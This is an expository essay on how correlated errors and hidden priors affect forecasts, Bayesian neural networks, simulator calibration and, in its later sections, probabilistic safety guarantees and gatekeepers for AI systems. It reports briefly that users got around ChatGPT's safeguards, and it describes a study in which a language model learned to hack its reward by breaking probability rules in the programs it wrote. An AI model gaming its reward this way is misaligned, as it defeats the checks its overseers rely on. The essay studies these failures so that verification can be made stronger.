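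### Correlated errors in election forecasts

A forecast of an American presidential election combines forecasts for the states. Polls in different states often err in the same direction, because pollsters everywhere may miss the same kinds of voters. A forecaster who treats the errors as independent assumes they will mostly cancel out.

Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of ten equally important states and needs to win at least five of them. The error in each state's lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, so she has a 77% chance of winning each one. In the next table, only the correlation between the errors varies.

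| Correlation between any two states' errors | Chance of winning at least five states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 82% |
| 1 | 77% |

The final forecasts in 2016 covered a similar range, although they used largely the same polls. The Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a more than 99% chance of winning, the *Huffington Post* 98%, the *New York Times* 85% and FiveThirtyEight 71%. Clinton led the polling averages in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, but she lost the election because she lost all three states, each by less than a percentage point.

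One of the main disagreements between the forecasters was over how much error the states would share. Nate Silver, who ran FiveThirtyEight, had argued before the election that misses in similar states would probably occur together. Sam Wang of the Princeton consortium acknowledged afterwards that he had underestimated the shared error. The forecasts also differed in other ways, such as how they treated undecided voters, and one election result cannot show which probability was right.

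In a 2018 study, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared thousands of polls with election results and found a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the stated margins of error implied. Much of the excess came from errors shared by polls of the same election. Averaging more polls reduces sampling error but not these shared errors.

For the 2020 election, Merlin Heidemanns, Andrew Gelman and Elliott Morris built a model for *The Economist* that included polling errors shared across the country and highly correlated errors between states with similar voting histories and populations. Its final forecast gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning and about 54.4% of the two-party vote. He won with 52.3%, after polls had overstated his support in most states. The model was confident despite the correlations because Biden's lead was much larger than Clinton's had been in 2016.

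A forecasting model can also have implausible correlations between states. In the simulated outcomes that FiveThirtyEight published in 2020, Gelman found a negative correlation between Donald Trump's vote shares in Washington and Mississippi. An unexpectedly good result for Trump in one state would have lowered the forecast for him in the other. The national probability and the individual state forecasts would not have shown this, so a forecaster also has to check pairs and groups of states.

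### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A Bayesian neural network has a prior on all the weights, which may number in the millions, usually an independent normal distribution for each. Nobody has opinions about individual weights, so it is more useful to judge the prior by which functions it makes likely.

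In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed that the prior on functions for a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens, if the weights are scaled to keep the output's variance stable. This happens because the output is a sum of many independent terms. In that limit, the outputs for any two inputs are jointly normal, and the network's design determines their correlation.

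In deep networks this correlation can become very high. The most common nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero. In a wide network that uses it and has no constant terms, each layer changes the correlation c between two inputs to

[√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Two unrelated inputs (c = 0) have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. A deep network drawn from this prior therefore tends to produce similar outputs for very different inputs.

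Wenzel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a practical network in 2020. They gave every weight of a 20-layer image classifier a standard normal prior, drew sets of weights from it, and applied each network to the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Each network put most of the images in one or a few classes. These classes varied between draws, so averaging over many draws gave each class a probability of about 10% for any single image. An analyst who checked the prior only for single images would have thought it neutral and missed its strong assumption that one or a few classes contain most of the images.

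They also found that the network predicted better when they artificially sharpened the posterior, and suggested the prior as a possible cause. Later work made this explanation less certain. Wilson and Izmailov showed in 2020 that narrower priors on the weights weakened the preference for one class, and that a little data was enough to change that preference. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran much more thorough simulations of the posterior and traced most of the benefit of sharpening to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images.

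Narrower priors solve only part of the problem. They lower the probability that each network assigns to its most likely class, but they do not make it better at distinguishing between images, because in the calculation above the correlation between inputs does not depend on the width of the weight priors.

Some researchers therefore start from a prior on functions. In 2022, for example, Tran and colleagues adjusted the priors on a network's weights until its functions resembled draws from a Gaussian process that the analyst had chosen, and they reported better predictions. However, a network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of the functions that a Gaussian process allows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors on functions can then be infinite, so methods that minimise it need some modification.

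Research from 2025 and 2026 has examined which parts of a network's function the prior still determines after training. When a network has more weights than data, its weights can move in many directions without changing its predictions for the training data. If we approximate the network as linear in its weights, the posterior along these directions is exactly the prior. One recent method keeps only the uncertainty along these directions, setting the variance to 1 there and to 0 along the others. In tests on large models, this method improved the match between confidence and accuracy and made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

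The same research explains why a common normal approximation to the posterior often fits the training data badly. In the full network, the sets of weights that give identical predictions are curved, so random steps along straight lines leave them. Both findings make the prior on functions more important, because predictions for unfamiliar inputs depend on directions in weight space that the training data don't constrain.

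### Reconciling a simulator's inputs and outputs

Scientists who use simulators often have beliefs about outputs as well as inputs. In the 1990s, the International Whaling Commission's scientists had information about the birth and death rates of bowhead whales, which were inputs to a population model, and separate information about the number of whales, which was an output. Their priors on the inputs also implied a prior on the number of whales through the model, so they had two priors for the same quantity.

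An earlier method treated the two priors as independent and then conditioned on the output matching the simulator's result. Robert Wolpert pointed out that the answer depended on how the analyst expressed the quantities, a problem known as the Borel paradox. David Poole and Adrian Raftery proposed *Bayesian melding* in 2000 to avoid this problem.

Let M(θ) be the output that the simulator produces from inputs θ. Melding first combines the two priors for the output φ by logarithmic pooling:

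pooled density of φ ∝ (induced density)^a × (separate density)^(1 − a).

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Poole and Raftery's standard choice is 1/2, which treats the two sources equally. An advantage of this pooling method is that the analyst gets the same result whether she updates both priors with new data before or after combining them.

To translate the pooled prior back to the inputs, she uses the reweighting formula given earlier, with the pooled density as the target:

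p(θ) ∝ (original prior of θ) × [separate density at M(θ) / induced density at M(θ)]^(1 − a).

In practice, the analyst runs the simulator on many sets of inputs drawn from the input prior and estimates the induced density from the outputs. She then weights each set by the second factor and by the likelihood of any data on the inputs or outputs, and resamples the sets in proportion to their weights.

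Melding works well when both priors contain real information. If the input priors are vague and numerous, it can give an accidental belief as much weight as an expert's. Suppose the engineer's simulator averages 100 failure rates with independent uniform priors. The induced prior for the average is then about 50%, give or take 3 points. Company records suggest 8.5%, also give or take 3. Equal pooling gives a prior centred near 31%, around seven standard deviations from the centre of each source. With 1,000 parts, the induced prior is narrower, so the centre of the pooled prior moves to about 46%.

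She could set a to 0, so that the records alone determine the prior for the average. But simulation would then fail because none of her draws would have an average near 8.5%. She would have to make the failure rates depend on a shared unknown before running the simulator.

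## What would a hidden belief do to a safety guarantee for an AI system?

Some AI safety researchers want to use probabilistic models to decide whether an AI system may take an action, allowing it if the estimated probability of harm is low enough. That estimate usually depends on many uncertain parameters, so it can reflect a confident belief that nobody chose.

### The proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their alternative has three parts:

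- The *world model* describes how the AI system affects its environment. Given a state and an action, it returns a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of such distributions.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It gives each pairing of an AI system with a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm.
- The *verifier* calculates that number or proves a limit on it.

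One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the system makes a sequence only if the verifier can show that the risk of harmful use is below a fixed limit.

The strongest verifiers on their scale prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof short enough for people to check. But the bound holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this but argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It makes explicit only the assumptions a modeller writes down. If a program has 1,000 independent priors, its code contains each prior but not the belief they together imply about a total.

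### Where the work stands in late 2026

Dalrymple launched a programme based on these ideas, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

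The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. Commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the team would have developed anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

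In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. It is building open-source tools that help AI agents produce software with proofs that it is correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million.

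Hidden priors matter less in much of this work. A proof that a program never reveals a password can cover every possible input, so it needs no probabilities for the inputs. But Ammann also hopes to extend the tools to power grids, epidemics, clinical trials and the economy, whose models usually have many uncertain parameters. As AI takes over more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. Such tools could usefully display the induced prior on the probability of harm.

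### How a correct proof can mislead

If a world model has unknown parameters θ, the probability of harm is an average over them:

P(harm) = ∫ P(harm | θ) × p(θ) dθ,

where p is the prior, or the posterior once there are data. The probability of harm is therefore a derived quantity. A verifier can prove without error that this average is below one in a million, but the proof shows only what follows from p, not whether p is reasonable.

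In an invented example, a system has 1,000 components, and each has an unknown probability of failing during a mission, with a uniform prior between 0 and 0.2. The system causes harm if more than 200 components fail.

Suppose first that the 1,000 probabilities are independent. Each component then has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent too. Let X be the number of failures. For any z above 1, the chance that X exceeds 200 is at most the expected value of z^X divided by z²⁰⁰. Independence turns that expected value into a product of 1,000 equal factors, so

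P(X > 200) ≤ (0.9 + 0.1z)¹⁰⁰⁰ / z²⁰⁰.

The right-hand side is smallest at z = 2.25, where it equals 1.125¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2.25²⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. This is a Chernoff bound, which is related to Hoeffding's inequality but tighter. The exact probability is about 10⁻²¹.

Now suppose that all the components share one unknown probability θ, perhaps because they came from the same production line. The uniform prior has density 5 between 0 and 0.2, so

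P(X > 200) = ∫ 5 × P(X > 200 | θ) dθ ≈ 0.023, with θ running from 0 to 0.2.

The chance of harm is 48% if θ is 0.2, 20% if θ is 0.19 and 5% if θ is 0.18, and it is negligible below about 0.16. Averaging over the prior gives 2.3%.

Every component has the same prior in both versions, but the probability of harm differs by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. A verifier should approve the first version under almost any safety standard and reject the second under most. Looking at pairs of components would not help much in telling the versions apart, because the correlation between two components' failures is only 0.04 in the second version.

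Test results may not correct the first version either. Suppose the developer runs every component once and 150 fail. The independent prior gave less than a one-in-a-million chance of that many failures or more. Updating it raises the estimated failure probability to 13.3% for each component that failed and lowers it to 9.6% for each that passed. The expected number of failures in the next run therefore rises only from 100 to about 102, and the probability of harm stays below 1 in 10¹⁸. With a shared probability, the same test would raise the expected number to about 151 and the probability of harm would be about 0.15%. The developer could detect the problem by comparing the 150 failures with the prior predictive distribution, but could not fix it by updating the independent prior.

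Independence can matter just as much with two components. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, a standard engineering method for combining failure rates, and suggest that similar reasoning could apply to a car's sensors or to several AI models that screen for malicious inputs. If two redundant components each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If the failures have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses.

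They also suggest a way to allow for errors in the world model. They argue that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and n = 100, that is about 37%. But this requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If 1% is only the overall chance of an error at each step, each step's error could occur in a different 1% of scenarios, and the model would then be certain to go wrong somewhere in the 100 steps.

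These calculations show what a guarantee could conceal. They are not evidence that any existing guarantee has failed in this way.

### Models written by language models

Dalrymple and colleagues expect experts to write world models by hand for simple or controllable environments, as in aircraft control. For more complex settings, they suggest that language models could write *probabilistic programs*, which combine ordinary code with random choices and can update those choices using data.

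A language model trained to write such programs may learn to cheat. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write programs that explain three yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the probability that the program itself reported for the data. Three outcomes have eight possible combinations, and a valid program's probabilities for them add up to 1. In both training runs, the model learned within the first few steps to raise its reward by breaking this rule, for example by adding a bonus to the program's score.

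Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language and proved that no program written in it can cheat in this way. A practical checker based on the same ideas rejected all 20 examples of cheating they collected and accepted an honest program. But this check would not catch a hidden belief. Both versions of the invented system are honest in this sense, because each one's probabilities for the possible outcomes add up to 1.

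*LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for getting priors from language models, includes a test in which the model must give a prior that expresses no information about a proportion. The paper reports that the model chose a uniform prior and calls this the correct and standard choice. Few statisticians would object to that choice for one proportion, but a program that asked the same question separately for each of 1,000 components would assemble the kind of product prior that implies a strong belief about the aggregate.

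Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested two language models on small regression problems. They asked the models for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, but not how the coefficients might be related. When they removed the predictors' names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every coefficient a standard normal prior, every time. With many predictors, this default would again imply the near-certainty about explained variance described earlier. Zou and Liu used at most ten predictors, so their results do not show how much harm this would do in a regression with many more.

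They also found that the language models repeated their mistakes, with error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If the correlation is 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by only about 2%, but an analyst who treated the answers as independent would calculate a reduction of more than 75%. Shared errors could also weaken the suggested approach of screening inputs with several AI models, although errors about regression coefficients may not predict errors in screening.

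On 18 further problems with 20 observations each, centring the prior on a language model's suggestion improved predictions in six cases, by 1.7% to 7.4% compared with the best conventional prior. It made predictions worse in four cases, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference in the other eight.

Language models have also estimated their own uncertainty poorly. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics with 95% intervals, and the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Newer models have since replaced those models, but in Zou and Liu's results from November 2026, nominal 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients.

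The direction of the errors matters even more for a model that adds up many estimates. On questions from an American health survey, the median estimate in tests by Hobor and colleagues was 18%, while the true median was 40%. If a world model took its failure rates from estimates like these, the errors would not cancel, and the total would be too low and too certain.

Hobor and colleagues could bring the intervals close to 95% coverage with conformal prediction, which widens them to match past errors. The method requires questions of the same kind with known answers, which may not exist for a new AI system. It also corrects each interval separately, so it does not show how the errors combine in a total.

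### Priors learned from older results

Modellers can also learn a prior from data, but the data may already contain an older model's assumptions. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) studies this problem in imaging, where the true picture is rarely available. Seismologists, for example, infer underground structure from waves recorded at the surface. The recordings determine some features of the structure and leave others completely undetermined, and an older reconstruction method fills in the rest using a built-in assumption. Researchers then train a neural network on an archive of these reconstructions and treat the result as a prior learned from data.

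Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that if the archive contains random draws from the older method's posterior, the learned prior improves on the old assumption only for features that the measurements can detect. Given those features, what the learned prior implies about the undetectable ones is exactly the old assumption, however large the archive is. Most real archives keep only the single best reconstruction for each measurement, which is worse because the learned prior then implies no uncertainty about the undetectable features once the detectable ones are known.

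If the old assumption is centred correctly but half as wide as the true distribution, a nominal 95% interval for an undetectable feature contains the true value 67% of the time. Measurements cannot reveal this error, because true states that differ only in undetectable features produce the same data. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad also trained neural networks on simulated archives for seismic imaging and groundwater flow. The networks' intervals missed the true value more often for undetectable features than for detectable ones. A network trained on true examples did not show this gap.

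They propose adding a second instrument that can detect some of the missing features, or widening the intervals using a few true examples, again by conformal prediction. Nineteen examples are enough for a 95% interval, but an interval that may miss only one time in a million would need 999,999. Widening the intervals is therefore unlikely to support guarantees about very rare harms.

The theorems are about reconstruction from indirect measurements, not AI safety, but dependence between components can be undetectable in the same way. Suppose the developer of the invented system has records of one component from each of many systems. About 10% of the components fail whether the probabilities within a system are independent or shared, so the developer can't tell the two versions apart from any number of such records. If the records cover two components from each system, both fail 1% of the time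 when the probabilities are independent and 1.33% of the time when they are shared. Establishing that difference at three standard errors takes about 8,000 pairs.

Complete runs are far more informative. If the probabilities are independent, a run has between 80 and 120 failures about 97% of the time. If they are shared within each system but vary between systems, the number of failures falls outside that range about 80% of the time. A few complete runs would therefore usually show which is true, provided that the developer can do them safely and thinks to check.

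### The cost of caution

A developer could also make the guarantee depend less on any one prior. The next table shows what different assumptions imply for the invented system.

| Assumption | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Independent uniform probabilities | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 99% weight on independent probabilities, 1% on a shared one | 0.02% |
| One shared uniform probability | 2.3% |
| Any failure probabilities from 0 to 0.2, with no prior on them | 0 to 48% |
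| A 10% chance of failure for each component, with any dependence between failures | 0 to 50% |

The fourth row uses a set of distributions instead of a single one, an approach called *imprecise probability*. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such sets in their definition and suggest using them to model human behaviour, which may be too complex to predict with a single distribution.

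Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, built a programming language for this purpose. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the chance of reaching the goal is between 36% and 81%. The programmer names each unknown probability. Choices with the same name share one unknown, and choices with different names vary separately, so readers can see which unknowns the program treats as shared.

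An exact calculation checks every combination of extreme values, which is 2ᵏ cases for k unknowns, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 components. Liell-Cock and Staton offer a faster method that always gives a valid range, but the range may be much wider than necessary. The worst case is easy to find for the invented system, because raising any failure probability raises the chance of harm. That case sets all 1,000 probabilities to 0.2, whether they share one name or have 1,000 separate ones.

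The bigger drawback is that a limit of 48% would stop almost any system from operating. To get a useful limit, the developer needs evidence that narrows the set. If she could establish that no component's failure probability exceeds 0.15, the worst case would fall from 48% to less than 1 in 100,000. This still assumes that failures are independent once the probabilities are fixed, which would be false if a power cut could make many components fail together. The last row of the table drops that assumption. The expected number of failures is 100 whether or not failures are independent, and harm requires at least 201, so the probability of harm cannot exceed 100/201.

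Other researchers have applied worst-case reasoning to an agent's choices as well as to its predictions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan for the worst case over a set of models, though so far only in finite settings.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping several theories of the world and acting on a cautious one. If one theory is right but we don't know which, following the majority can mean ignoring a correct prediction of harm. Following only the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but it would give an implausible theory as much influence as a well-supported one. The paper's rule instead multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with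 the largest product.

Suppose the developer of the invented system gives 99% weight to independent probabilities and 1% to a shared one. An ordinary Bayesian average puts the probability of harm at 0.02%, far above 10⁻²¹. The cautious rule gives 2.3%, and would give the same answer for any weight on the shared version above about 10⁻¹⁹. This example only illustrates the rule, because the theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not guarantee the rule's answer before there are data.

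The theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one true distribution, that the true theory is on a finite or countable list and has positive prior probability, and that the theories predict different distributions of data. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's prediction, but the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that their proof fails for uncountable collections of theories, and they cite examples of inconsistency by Freedman and by Diaconis and Freedman.

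They also derive bounds for data that are not independent. These bounds hold only with a chosen level of confidence, and a higher level generally makes them looser, which blocks more actions that would have been safe. The method also requires a good approximation to the posterior over theories, which is hard to compute for a large world model.

The cautious rule works for the invented system because the developer thought to include a shared failure probability. If every theory on her list treated the components as independent, none would predict the 2.3%.
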